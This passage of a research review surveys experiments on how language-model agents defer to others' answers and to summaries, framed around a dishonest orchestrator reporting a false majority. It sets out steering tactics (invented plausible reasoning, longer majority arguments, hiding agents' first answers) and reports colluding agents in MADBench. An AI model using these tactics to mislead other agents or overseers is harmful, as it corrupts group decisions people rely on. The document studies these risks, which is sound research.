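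An average is not necessarily more dangerous than the full list. In a further experiment, reported in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) found that when the information was honest, accuracy improved by comparable amounts whether people saw all the estimates or just their average. When the organiser is dishonest, the full list has the advantage that a participant can check the average against it.

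### Trust in the organiser

None of these experiments gave participants a reason to suspect whoever supplied the figures. The officers and planners were in classes or degree programmes, and probably expected the organisers to report results honestly. People who knew that a summariser had an interest in the outcome might have changed their answers less. They might also have discounted accurate summaries, making their own answers less accurate.

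There is little evidence that people resist false figures when they are implausible. The transportation planners moved toward a histogram that the researchers had designed to be surprising, and participants trained in mathematics moved toward false areas for shapes they could see. Neither experiment tested claims that hardly anyone could believe. Most of the Delphi experiments were small and decades old, and the planners received false feedback on only one goal, so these experiments don't provide a reliable estimate of how λ falls as a claim becomes less believable.

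The more important difference from model systems is that participants saw numbers, votes or download counts with few or no reasons attached. The planners' false histogram came with no written comments. An orchestrator that invents a majority in prose can also invent arguments for it. These might persuade agents that would have resisted a bare number or, if the arguments are bad, reveal that the majority is false.

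## Experiments on how model agents respond to others' views

Language model agents may ignore a majority almost completely or follow it nearly every time, depending on the model, the question and what the agent can see when it answers again. The reliance weight λ is easiest to measure when the answers are numbers, but most experiments on model agents use questions with a single right answer. In those experiments, the closest equivalent to λ is the share of agents that adopt the others' answer because they read it.

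In nearly all of these experiments, agents read one another's answers directly, so the results show how agents react to a majority they believe is real. A dishonest orchestrator would rely on the same reaction when reporting a false majority.

### Three small models and a jar of disks

In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) ran the closest counterpart to Lorenz and colleagues' Zurich experiment. They showed 14 photographs of a glass jar holding between 38 and 589 plastic disks to three small models from different developers: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each model first estimated the number of disks on its own. Groups with one copy of each model then discussed the picture in a simulated chat room, in messages of about seven words, until they agreed on a number. Finally, each model gave a private estimate,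 which could be its first number, the agreed number or a new one.

The researchers measured squared error on a logarithmic scale. The last column of the table converts each figure into the equivalent error for a single estimate.

| Estimate | Mean squared log error | Equivalent to being wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 0.230 | 3.0 |
| Average of the group's first estimates | 0.195 | 2.8 |
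| Number the group agreed on | 0.164 | 2.5 |
| One model after the discussion | 0.159 | 2.5 |

Discussion therefore improved on simple averaging, although the estimates were still poor. In another condition, each model saw only the other two models' numbers and revised its estimate once. This also reduced the error, but less than conversation did. The conversations lasted up to ten rounds and had to end in agreement, so the comparison doesn't show whether the models gained from one another's reasons or just from having more chances to revise.

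Groups of three copies of one model agreed on numbers that were no more accurate than the average of their first estimates, probably because copies tend to make the same mistakes. Gemini's own estimates were more accurate than those of the mixed groups, so the mixed groups may have improved partly because the weaker models moved toward Gemini. The averaging models predict this movement if the most accurate agent has the smallest λ.

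Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues then had the same models rate 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that had accepted half of them for oral presentation and rejected the rest. Mixed groups again did better than the average of their first ratings, and groups of copies of one model again gained nothing. On 82 of the 100 papers, the private ratings after the discussion matched the agreed rating exactly. A model that started from a different rating and ended on the agreed one has a λ of 1 with respect to the agreed rating. But the models had helped to negotiate that rating and had already endorsed it, so they might rely less on a figure from an orchestrator.

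### Why agents must also reconsider alone

A model may give a different answer the second time it is asked, even if it has learned nothing about others' views. An experimenter who attributes every change to those views will therefore overestimate λ. To avoid this, the experimenter needs a control in which the same agent starts from the same first answer and reconsiders alone.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five copies of GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The analysis covered 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. In separate runs from the same first answer, each agent reconsidered alone as a control, after seeing the other four answers, and after seeing those answers with the reasoning for them.

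Agents changed their answers in 47% of cases after seeing the others' answers and in 37% when they reconsidered alone. The published counts show how much the two sets of changes overlapped.

| | Changed after seeing the others' answers | Kept its answer after seeing them |
|---|---|---|
| Changed when reconsidering alone | 1,342 | 581 |
| Kept its answer when reconsidering alone | 1,094 | 2,183 |

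More than half of the changes that followed seeing other agents' answers came from agents that also changed their answers when alone. In 581 cases, an agent changed its answer when alone but kept it after seeing the others' answers. Other agents' views may therefore sometimes make an agent less likely to change its answer, although random variation between runs could also explain these cases.

Of the 3,277 answers that agents kept when they only reconsidered the question, 960 (29%) were changed to another agent's answer. This is a reasonable estimate of λ for GPT-4o on these questions, but it is probably slightly high. Some of the 960 switches may have been chance, since an agent that kept its answer in one control run might have changed it in the next. Repeating the control several times would give a better estimate.

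The control must also use the same wording as the condition it is compared with. On another set of science questions, GPT-4o changed 9% of its answers when asked to answer again and 17% when asked to reconsider. Models also differ greatly in stability. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when reconsidering alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. For a model as unstable as Qwen3-Plus, a difference between answers before and after a summary, without a control, would be very weak evidence of the summary's influence.

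Having agents reconsider alone shows what they do without any information about the group. To measure steering, an investigator still needs a replay with a faithful summary.

Following others did not reliably help or harm GPT-4o. Of the 960 switches, 349 were from a wrong answer to the right one, 295 were from the right answer to a wrong one, and 316 were from one wrong answer to another. The majority vote was right on 77.35% of the experiment's 4,900 questions whether the agents reconsidered alone or read one another's full reasoning, although reading the reasoning used 57% more tokens.

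### What makes others' views more persuasive

An agent's accuracy depends heavily on how many of its peers are correct. Hao and colleagues also constructed sets of four peer answers and varied how many were correct. The agent reading them was right 6% of the time when none were correct, 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three. The steep rise between one and two correct answers resembles the threshold models of biased consensus. At these rates, a summary that misreported one of two correct peers as wrong would reduce the agent's accuracy from 61% to 14%.

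Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, studied an agent that reads five peers' answers and reasons and then makes the final decision. The agent acts as a judge rather than a panel member, but the experiment still shows how other agents can lead a model to a wrong answer. The researchers instructed zero to five of the peers to argue for a wrong answer, on tasks that included MMLU-Pro questions, questions about social stereotypes and the choice of software tools. Most models coped with one or two of these peers, but their accuracy fell sharply with three. With all five, the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B dropped below 10%. A model trained to reason at length before answering was similarly vulnerable.

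More capable opponents were also more persuasive. The researchers didn't label any peer as an expert, so the deciding agent could judge expertise only from the arguments. Arguments by Qwen2.5 14B misled it more than those by the smaller Qwen2.5 7B, and GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4o mini. In several tasks, Qwen2.5 14B misled other Qwen models more than GPT-4o did, perhaps because models are more easily persuaded by the style of their own family. An orchestrator built on the same model as its agents might have a similar advantage.

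To test the effect of length, Ko and colleagues had a single opponent argue for the wrong answer in one sentence to three paragraphs. Longer arguments lowered the deciding agent's accuracy. Since a longer argument usually makes more points, the test doesn't separate the effect of length from that of content. Appeals to credibility or logic could sway the agent further, depending on the model and the task.

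An orchestrator can supply all these cues itself. It can describe the majority's case in three paragraphs and the dissenter's in one line, or rewrite a weak argument so that it reads like the work of a stronger model.

The orchestrator could also invent an argument. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues gave an agent a correct starting answer and showed it one peer's wrong answer, varying the text that came with that answer. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

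| Text accompanying the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 20% | 23% |
| A claim that the answer is correct | 65% | 24% | 38% |
| General discussion that doesn't solve the question | 78% | 12% | 36% |
| Plausible but wrong reasoning | 87% | 37% | 54% |

These rates are much higher than one would expect in an ordinary discussion because the researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the differences between rows are more informative than the rates themselves. Plausible false reasoning was the most persuasive text for all three models. Compared with a bare claim, discussion with no real content made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to. A good invented argument may therefore make a false majority more convincing, while a poor one can make it less convincing to some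 models.

### Agents that give in but keep their premise

An agent that joins the majority may still represent the fact that led it to its original answer. Ni and Zou (2026) tested this in *Silent Dissent* with questions that require an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is, a model has to work out that the country is Spain. After an agent had answered correctly, three scripted peers gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and a moderator asked the agent to answer again.

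The researchers then looked for the intermediate fact inside the model as it began its second answer. They used the Jacobian lens, a technique that translates a model's internal activity into the words it is ready to produce. Their score is the share of readings in which the original fact ranked among the top 100 words or word pieces, minus the same share for an unrelated fact. A score of zero means the two facts ranked that high equally often.

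Another version of the test replaced the agent's first answer with a note that it had submitted one. The scores in the table cover only agents that gave in.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Score, first answer visible | Score, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
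| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

When the first answer was hidden, all four models still represented the original fact while stating the majority's answer. They must have worked the fact out again from the question, since they could not have copied it from their earlier answer. When the first answer was visible, Llama showed almost no trace of the fact. But a low score is weak evidence that a model has abandoned the fact, because scores also fell sharply when a coordinator ordered agents to give a particular answer.

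An agent can also represent a fact without believing it. When the researchers artificially strengthened the representation of the original fact in agents that had given in, the smaller Qwen model returned to its first answer in 41% of cases and the larger one in 19%. Strengthening an unrelated fact had this effect in only 8% and 9% of cases, respectively. Strengthening the original fact had almost no effect on Gemma or Llama.

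With Qwen3.5-4B, Ni and Zou continued the discussion for several rounds and reduced earlier rounds to one-line moderator summaries, because agents that read everything word for word began to answer with "correct" or "identical". Among agents that gave in every time, the score fell from 0.86 in the first round after the peers spoke to 0.54 in the third. The premise therefore remained detectable even when the agents saw earlier rounds only as summaries. Ni and Zou did not compare accurate summaries with slanted ones, and the fall may have come from repeated pressure as much as from the summaries.

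A panel's stated agreement can thus exaggerate how far its members have changed their minds. But when copies of each model debated freely, votes based on the agents' internal answers were no more accurate in the first round of revision than votes based on their stated ones.

Hiding an agent's first answer from it has the most striking effect on λ. Suppose five agents have all chosen to delay a software update, and the orchestrator tells each of them that the other four chose release. If each agent gives in independently at the rates Ni and Zou measured for Qwen3.5-4B, a majority for release forms less than 1% of the time when agents can see their first answers and about 99% of the time when they can't. This assumes that agents respond to a summary as they did to the three peers. If they do, a designer who leaves an agent's earlier answer out of the prompt to save tokens could let a false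 summary reverse the group's decision almost every time, when it otherwise rarely would.

Having no earlier answer of its own may also help explain why Ko and colleagues' deciding agent was so easily misled. When Ni and Zou had Qwen3.5-4B agents give their first answer only after hearing from peers, 62% gave the peers' wrong answer. Showing agents their own first answer doesn't protect every model, though. Llama agents switched to the peers' answer more often when they could see their first answer.

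### Experiments that found little influence

In some experiments, agents hardly followed one another. In *MADBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the security of debates in which five agents answer, read one another's full responses and answer again before an orchestrator decides the result. They instructed some of the agents to argue for wrong answers. On 100 factual questions with GPT-4o, at most 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. The rate was highest when three of the five agents colluded on the same wrong answer.

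That figure greatly understates the damage to the group's final answers. With three colluding agents, the group wrongly answered 28.3% of the questions it had answered correctly without an attack. In one example from the published logs, the agents were asked for the highest-grossing film. Two honest agents first answered *Avatar*, which was correct, while three colluding agents answered *Avengers: Endgame*. After reading the colluders' answers and searching their documents again, the honest agents didn't adopt the wrong film, but they described the evidence as inconclusive or ambiguous. The orchestrator then chose *Avengers: Endgame* because a majority supported it.

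A count of agents that switch to a wrong answer may miss this kind of retreat. Much of the damage also came from the orchestrator's decision rather than from honest agents changing their answers. Even so, the orchestrator resisted colluders better than a simple vote would. Three colluders can win every vote among five agents, but the orchestrator avoided their answer in most cases, sometimes by comparing the agents' evidence. When Liu and colleagues instructed the orchestrator to ignore the agents and return a wrong answer, it did so every time, though this result concerns its power to decide rather than steering.

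The share of previously correct results that turned wrong fell from 28.3% with GPT-4o to 6.9% with GPT-5 and 3.3% with GPT-6 Astra. The last figure is two of 61 questions, so the gap between the two newer models is too small to support a conclusion. Because the researchers changed the model for every agent and the orchestrator together, the drop may have come from honest agents that were harder to mislead, an orchestrator that weighed evidence better, or colluders that carried out their instructions less effectively. The 3.26% maximum applies only to GPT-4o, so it is not evidence about λ in the newer models.

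Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, found even less movement in simulated social networks of 100 agents, most of them running Llama-3.1-8B. The agents privately estimated quantities published by the World Bank, had a chance to discuss them on the network, and then estimated them again. Their opinions on contested political topics changed during the simulation, but their estimates barely did. On two of the six quantities, the squared log error changed by less than 0.0005 on average.

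This is weak evidence about how agents would treat a summary. Announcements on the network invited agents to discuss each quantity, but only about 38 of the 100 agents replied to or mentioned them, and no one sent the agents an average of the group's estimates. For political opinions, the private questionnaire did include something close to a summary, the average position of the posts each agent had seen, along with a reminder of the agent's previous answer. When Bin Tareaf removed both, opinions became more extreme. This suggests that the stated average had been pulling opinions toward it, though removing the reminder may also have contributed to the change.

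### Why the results disagree

GPT-4o was misled much less often in MADBench than in Hao and colleagues' experiment. In the latter, about 26% of the agents that started with the right answer on MMLU-Pro switched to another agent's wrong answer after seeing the others' answers, compared with at most 3.26% in MADBench. But about 24% of the agents that started with the right answer on MMLU-Pro also changed to a wrong one when they reconsidered alone. Hao and colleagues had selected questions on which copies of the model disagreed, so its answers were especially likely to vary. Most of the gap between the two experiments could therefore reflect GPT-4o's uncertainty about these questions rather than its deference to other agents.

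The MADBench agents could also search documents. In another run of the film question, colluders sent one honest agent three reports naming *Avengers: Endgame*. The honest agent searched its documents, found no firm evidence for the claim and kept *Avatar*. GPT-4o had no such documents for the MMLU-Pro questions. In the discussions about the invented person "Noah", agents had neither documents nor prior knowledge to check the others' claims against, and the fitted λ was high.

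Agents can yield to a majority even when an answer is checkable, if they can't do the checking themselves. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) gave agents logic puzzles in which they had to work out which players always lie, which always tell the truth and which may do either. Each puzzle has one provable solution, yet pressure from the majority discouraged agents from correcting mistakes on their own. The strength of the models and the diversity of the team affected success most, while the order of discussion and whether agents could see one another's confidence mattered less.

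The quality of the evidence also affects how much models rely on others' views. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave nine models a version of the information cascade task, with one private clue and the decisions of up to three advisers. It measured each source's influence against Bayes' rule, where a weight of 1 is correct. In a legal task where each clue or adviser was right only 55% of the time, the models gave advisers a weight above 1.55 and their own clue a weight of 0.81. In medical and investment tasks with more reliable evidence, they gave every source too little weight. These weights are not values of λ, and the effect on the models' stated confidence was small: their confidence averaged 57% when the correct probability in the legal task was 55%. But the pattern suggests that agents rely too heavily on a reported majority when the evidence is weakest.

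Models differ widely even on the same task, and a bigger model isn't always more independent. With their first answers visible, 39% of Qwen3.6-27B agents gave in to the scripted peers, compared with 8% of agents using the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. Ni and Zou tested each model on facts it could already state correctly, so the two models faced partly different questions, but both started from correct answers.

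In the software company's deliberation, an agent with access to the test reports could discover that the update erases saved settings even if the summary didn't mention it, but it could not look up how many other agents favour delay. A capable agent may therefore be easier to mislead about the other agents' opinions than about facts it can check.

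## Audits of what model-written summaries leave out

Researchers have audited summaries from models that weren't told to favour any side, and found that the summaries represent unusual opinions slightly but consistently less well than common ones. The largest audit used a rating scale instead of shares of votes, so it doesn't give b directly.

### Three thousand opinions and a trained judge

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open-ended, such as how AI had changed people's lives. Five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote 750 summaries of sets of these opinions.

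Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions and rated a summary on a five-point scale for four qualities:

- representativeness, or how well it reflected the rater's own perspective
- informativeness, or how much useful information it gave
- neutrality, or how balanced it was
- policy approval, or whether the rater would want policymakers to use it.

The researchers used these ratings to train a small language model, DeliberationJudge, which predicts how a person with a given opinion would rate a summary. Its scores correlated with people's ratings at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model they tried. DeliberationJudge then scored summaries by 18 models. Average scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the choice of model made little difference.

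The researchers first looked for minority opinions by asking people whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. They collected 1,000 new opinions on US tariffs and another 1,000 on the effect of AI on people's lives. Opinions from those who answered yes had lower representativeness scores than the rest, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

They also used software to find opinions with unusual meanings. It converted each opinion into a list of numbers representing its content, sorted the opinions into groups, and compared each one with its 20 nearest neighbours. The most isolated tenth of each group counted as minority opinions. Across all ten questions, these scored about 0.036 lower than the rest, and the gap was similar for every model.

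Random subsets of the same size differed from the remaining opinions by only about 0.001. Almost no difference is expected for a random subset, so this comparison shows that the gap isn't due to chance, but not that it is large. On the raters' five-point scale, 0.036 is about 0.3 points and 0.08 is about 0.6. These are averages, so the summary may have dropped some opinions entirely even where the average gap is modest.

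### What the minority measures miss

Neither method identifies the smaller side in a vote. On tariffs, the software looked for unusual opinions separately among people who expected a positive effect, a negative effect or neither. It would therefore count someone as a minority for giving a strange argument for the more popular side, but not for giving a common argument for the less popular side. One opinion it picked out was that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race.

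People's own judgments of whether their view was rare have a different weakness, because they didn't know what the others had written. Some who thought their view was rare had only said they were unsure, as many others had. Fewer than one in ten of the opinions that either method picked out were picked out by both.

These results suggest that a summary of the software company's deliberation would underplay an agent with an unusual reason, whichever side the agent took. They don't show whether the summary would understate support for delay. The researchers recorded which side people took on tariffs, so the same data could be used to compare the two sides directly.

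DeliberationJudge may also account for some of the gap. If it often fails to recognise an unusual opinion in a summary, it will give that opinion a low score even when the summary reports it well. Ratings from people who hold unusual opinions would help separate the judge's errors from the summarisers'.

### Two values of b for one summary

Suppose twelve agents discuss whether to release a software update. Nine favour release and three favour delay, so actual support for release is 0.75. The orchestrator writes a ten-clause summary and gives the minority one clause. Measured by share of text, reported support is 0.9, so b (reported minus actual support) is +0.15. If the orchestrator uses that clause to state correctly that three of the twelve agents favour delay, reported support measured by the stated count is 0.75 and b is zero.

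The table shows b for this summary and three variations.

| Summary | b by share of text | b by stated support |
|---|---|---|
| One clause in ten for delay, giving its support as three agents | +0.15 | 0 |
| One clause in ten for delay, giving its support as one agent | +0.15 | +0.17 |
| One clause in ten for delay, calling the panel evenly split | +0.15 | −0.25 |
| Five clauses for each side, giving the split as nine to three | −0.25 | 0 |

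In the third row, the two measures have opposite signs. Stated support better measures what agents learn about the vote from a summary. Share of text may better indicate how persuasive each side will seem, since a longer argument for a wrong answer misled more models in Ko and colleagues' experiment.

Giving every agent equal space is not always the right target, however. If all nine supporters of release cite the same test report, one clause can state their case, while three dissenters with separate findings need three clauses. It is therefore also useful to compare the share of each side's distinct points that the summary keeps. If the supporters made ten points and the dissenters made three, the summary with nine clauses for release and one for delay keeps 90% of the supporters' points and 33% of the dissenters'.

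Published measures differ in similar ways. *MoDS* (Balepur, Siu and colleagues, 2025) had models cite their sources and measured the share of documents each summary cited. It also measured fairness, by comparing the balance of "yes" and "no" documents among the citations with an even split, and faithfulness, by comparing it with the split in the input. The summary in the table's last row would be perfectly fair by this definition but not faithful. *REFER* (2025) compares shares of opinion after splitting a summary's compound sentences into single statements, so that a sentence with three arguments doesn't count as one statement.

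A measure for opinions on a scale has to take distance into account. *WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) uses the Wasserstein distance, the average distance opinions would have to move to turn one distribution into another. Suppose three agents put the chance of a failed release at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the summary gives about 50% for all three. The mean is correct, so b is zero, but the Wasserstein distance is 27 percentage points because the summary leaves out the disagreement.

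Thakur and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing reviews for a model to summarise, one that matched the spread of opinion among all reviewers and one that aimed for variety. When a panel of models judged whether the answers reflected how common each view was, matching the spread scored 8 percentage points higher. The two methods did about equally well when the panel checked only whether each view appeared.

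A general score for similarity to the source is a poor substitute for these measures. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) notes that systems may suppress minority views even when their summaries are close in meaning to the source.

### Following individual claims

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Outcomes*, present a method called RIVER that follows separate pieces of information through a discussion. It works in four steps:

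1. A language model splits each agent's answer into atomic claims, each stating one thing. It keeps details such as numbers, conditions and expressions of doubt.
2. A model scores how closely each claim matches the other agents' claims, from 0 to 1. Scores below 0.75 count as no match.
3. Each claim also gets a stance score, from 0 if the agent rejects it to 1 if the agent strongly supports it.
4. The method combines these scores into measures of convergence, exploration and retention.

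Convergence is how far agents express the same information and take the same view of it. For each claim, RIVER finds the best match in another agent's answer and multiplies the match score by 1 minus the difference in stance. For example, if two agents' claims that the tests were thorough have a match score of 0.9 and their stances are 1 and 0.6, the result is 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.54. Informational Unity is the average of these results over all claims and pairs of agents.

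Exploration covers the number of distinct claims in the group and the share that go beyond the original source. Retention covers how much of the source still appears in the agents' answers and how long the claims the agents added last.

Jiang and colleagues tested five ways of running a discussion on 40 short news cases. Five GPT-4o mini agents discussed each case in four separate cycles, covering causes, consequences, reactions and possible responses. Each cycle had four stages.

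- In free discussion, agents could read all earlier answers and respond as they liked.
- In the nominal group technique, they wrote down ideas alone before sharing them anonymously and discussing them.
- In Delphi, a moderator model compiled anonymous feedback, and the agents revised their answers privately.
- In Policy Delphi, the moderator instead set out the positions on each issue and the reasons for them.
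- In brainwriting, each agent received one anonymous contribution to build on and passed the result along.

Every method except free discussion had a basic version and a full version with added instructions, such as to preserve minority views or give arguments on both sides. The table shows averages over all stages, including each agent's final private summary.

| Method | Unity | Distinct claims | Share of source retained |
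|---|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 0.37 | 13.5 | 0.71 |
| Nominal group, basic | 0.52 | 10.4 | 0.77 |
| Nominal group, full | 0.32 | 13.2 | 0.51 |
| Delphi, basic | 0.50 | 10.9 | 0.75 |
| Delphi, full | 0.28 | 14.9 | 0.63 |
| Policy Delphi, basic | 0.49 | 10.6 | 0.68 |
| Policy Delphi, full | 0.24 | 16.5 | 0.55 |
| Brainwriting, basic | 0.30 | 14.3 | 0.75 |
| Brainwriting, full | 0.17 | 18.2 | 0.69 |

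Nominal group, Delphi and Policy Delphi all pool the agents' answers, so every agent reads the same material. In the basic versions of these methods, the number of distinct claims fell by 35% on average between the first and last stages of a cycle. It rose by 13% in basic brainwriting, where each agent reads something different. Unity started at 0.36 in both cases, then rose to 0.63 with pooling and fell to 0.29 in brainwriting.

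This narrowing can happen without biased summaries. In basic Delphi, the moderator was instructed to preserve every distinct item and merge only near-duplicates. In free discussion, where agents could read one another's answers directly, the number of distinct claims still fell by about 30% over a cycle. Blaming the orchestrator for all of the narrowing would therefore overestimate displacement, because a faithful summary would probably have caused much of it too. In the basic nominal group, agents were also told not to add new claims after the first stage, and this instruction caused part of the narrowing there.

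The added instructions increased the number of distinct claims in all 40 cases for every method. In Delphi, the number rose by 37%, but agents shared fewer claims and retained less of the source. Each agent wrote only one paragraph per stage, so new points may have displaced old ones.

This doesn't show that telling a moderator to protect minority views makes its summary more faithful. The added instructions changed the agents' task as well as the moderator's, and a counterargument that an agent invents on request doesn't count as a minority view preserved by the summary. RIVER also scored the agents' answers, not the moderator's feedback. Applying the same steps to a summary and the answers it summarizes would measure more directly what the summary left out.

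Jiang and colleagues checked Unity against human assessments in three small datasets and found correlations from 0.64 to 0.99. They did not validate their exploration and retention measures this way.

### Information lost between agents

Agents can lose much information even when they read one another's answers in full. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, gave each agent some of the facts about a moral dilemma or news topic and tracked which facts still appeared in anyone's answer. They focused on critical facts, whose omission could change how someone judges the issue. After three rounds, discussions among GPT-4.1 agents had lost up to 72% of these facts. The loss was 22% to 38% with Gemini 3 and 22% to 30% with Qwen 3.5.

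The later answers tended to keep general claims but lose conditions and specific evidence. In the software company's discussion, "the update sometimes erases saved settings" might become "some risks remain". An orchestrator that summarised only the latest answers could report them accurately and omit the most important fact.

A fact that no agent mentions in one round can return in the next. Jiang and colleagues saw some source information reappear after agents had dropped it. But agents that see only a summary of the discussion can bring back such a fact only if one of them still has it elsewhere, such as in its own instructions or documents.

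*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that agents rarely failed outright to pass on information. The researchers ran 7,300 debates on tasks such as medical questions, finance and programming. They then had a language model label what went wrong in 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. The model applied the label "poor information sharing" to only 29 of these, less than 1%. Far more often, agents received a correction or a better answer and did not adopt it.

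In the standard format of these debates, agents saw one another's answers, confidence and explanations, so the results give little evidence of how much a summariser would lose. They give more evidence of what happens to a correct minority answer when every agent can read it. In 13.5% of debates, at least one agent in the minority started with the right answer but the group finished with a wrong one. In 5.8%, the group started with a wrong majority and finished with the minority's right answer.

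As groups grew from three agents to seven, suppression of a correct minority rose from 11.4% to 17.7% of debates, and rescue fell from 7.9% to 2.5%. Among debates that ended in one or the other, the correct minority lost 59% of the time with three agents and 88% with seven. A summary that understates the minority's support would add to a disadvantage that exists even without a summary.

Pitre and colleagues also found a "moderator or hierarchy failure" in 42.9% of the failed debates. The more specific label for most of these was unstable coordination, meaning that the group drifted or kept changing direction, so the figure does not measure how often a moderator distorted the discussion. Weak oversight between rounds appeared in 348 debates, and a failure to combine the answers or select the right one in 219.

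### When an omission counts as bias

One objection to these audits is that every summary has to leave something out. One of the unusual opinions in the deliberation study came from a person who uses AI to ferment kombucha, and a summary of opinions about AI can reasonably omit it. Lower scores for such opinions may partly reflect a sensible judgment about relevance.

The objection is weaker when omissions depend on something unrelated to relevance, such as where an opinion appears in the input. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise European Parliament debates. The models systematically left out speeches from the middle of a debate. They also represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully, and they represented left-of-centre parties better than other parties.

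*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested two models on lists of 500 and 1,000 comments and found that representativeness did not consistently rise or fall with a comment's position, although the paper's introduction lists order bias among its findings. In a list of 1,000 short comments, someone else has probably made the same point as a comment the model overlooks, so the overlooked comment's score barely falls. Order could still matter for a parliamentary speaker or a lone dissenter on a panel of five, who each need a mention of their own.

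Leading speakers may open and close a debate, so the relevance of their speeches could explain part of the order effect in the parliamentary summaries. But the effect shrank significantly when Cunningham and colleagues had the models summarise each speech separately before combining the results. The original procedure had therefore left out material that the same models could use. Asking the models to give all speakers equal attention made no difference.

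Limited space also doesn't fully explain the omissions. In Balepur and colleagues' tests, a GPT-4 model from 2023 received about ten documents at once, with instructions to use as many as possible, but cited only 52% to 67% of them. When it first summarised each document separately, its final summaries cited 79% to 89% in almost the same number of sentences.

An investigator can test for an order effect by shuffling the agents' answers and asking for a new summary. If the summary drops whichever answer is in the middle, relevance can't be the reason. To test for a preference between sides, the investigator can check whether the summary omits points for delay more often than equally relevant points for release.

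Even omissions that favour neither side are more likely to leave out all of a small group's points than all of a large group's. If a summariser has a 40% chance of dropping each point, regardless of who made it, a side with nine points will almost never lose them all, but a side with three will do so 6% of the time, and a dissenter's only point will be dropped 40% of the time.

*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) describes balanced justified representation, a proposed standard for deciding which groups a summary must include. A group deserves a statement if its members share a view and it is large enough in proportion to the whole. If a summary of twelve agents' views has room for four points, each point corresponds to three agents, so the three who favour delay deserve one. If it has room for only three points, a group needs four agents, so those three no longer qualify.

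This standard suits a summary meant to represent people's preferences, but it is less suitable for a panel trying to find the right answer, because it would let the orchestrator leave out the only agent that noticed the erased settings.

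## Experiments with a summarising model inside the group

Several research teams have had a language model summarise a discussion and measured what the group did next. Their experiments show how groups behave with a summariser and sometimes how far members move toward the reported view. They don't measure displacement (d), the difference a slant makes, because none of the teams discussed here kept a group's first answers the same and varied only the slant of the summary.

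### A panel of models with a mediator

The model-only Delphi panels run by Lorenz and Fritz come closest to the full cycle. Five copies of one model each take a different expert persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer, and write an estimate with reasons. A mediator model reads the anonymous answers and reports summary statistics, the main arguments for higher and lower values, and where the panel agrees or disagrees. The mediator is instructed to keep the summary neutral and not to recommend a value.

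In the paper's headline result, panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 predicted how well various AI agents had scored on cybersecurity tests, and their predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.91 to 0.98. For these predictions the researchers averaged a single round of answers without using the mediator, so no panellist read a summary.

The researchers used summaries only when they repeated three studies that had originally used human experts. Two were about the help language models might give cybercriminals, and the third was about sea level rise from melting ice sheets. The panels in these repeated studies answered twice, with one summary in between.

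In the cybercrime study on ransomware, panellists running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task before the summary and 0.5 points after it. If they all moved the same fraction of the way toward the reported mean, that fraction (the reliance weight λ) was about 0.8. A separate measure of disagreement within each panel implies lower values: about 0.6 for Opus 4.1, 0.2 for GPT-5.1 and 0.25 for the human experts in the original study. These are only rough estimates of λ because they don't account for changes panellists might have made if they had reconsidered without seeing the summary.

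The summaries did little to reduce the difference between the two models. Panellists with the same persona but different models were 4.8 points apart before the summary and 4.4 after it. Each panel ran on one model and read only its own summaries, so neither model's answers could influence the other's. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that first-round disagreement and the gap between models are better signs of uncertainty than the spread of a panel's final answers.

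### How an accurate summary removed the right answer

In the ransomware study, one panel lost its only correct reading of a question after a summary with accurate figures. The briefing gave the share of victims who pay a ransom (30%) and the average payment among those who do ($550,000). The question was meant to ask about the average payment among victims who pay, and the human experts read it that way, but it could also mean the average over all successful attacks, including those where nobody pays, which is $165,000. With each model, four of the five panellists started from this lower figure.

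The Opus mediator reported a minimum of $170,000, a mean of $254,000 and a maximum of $575,000, and described one expert's estimate as notably higher. These figures were correct, so summary bias (b) was zero. The panellist who had answered $575,000 then lowered its estimate to $275,000, moving 93% of the way to the mean, and explained that it was an outlier and should moderate its estimate.

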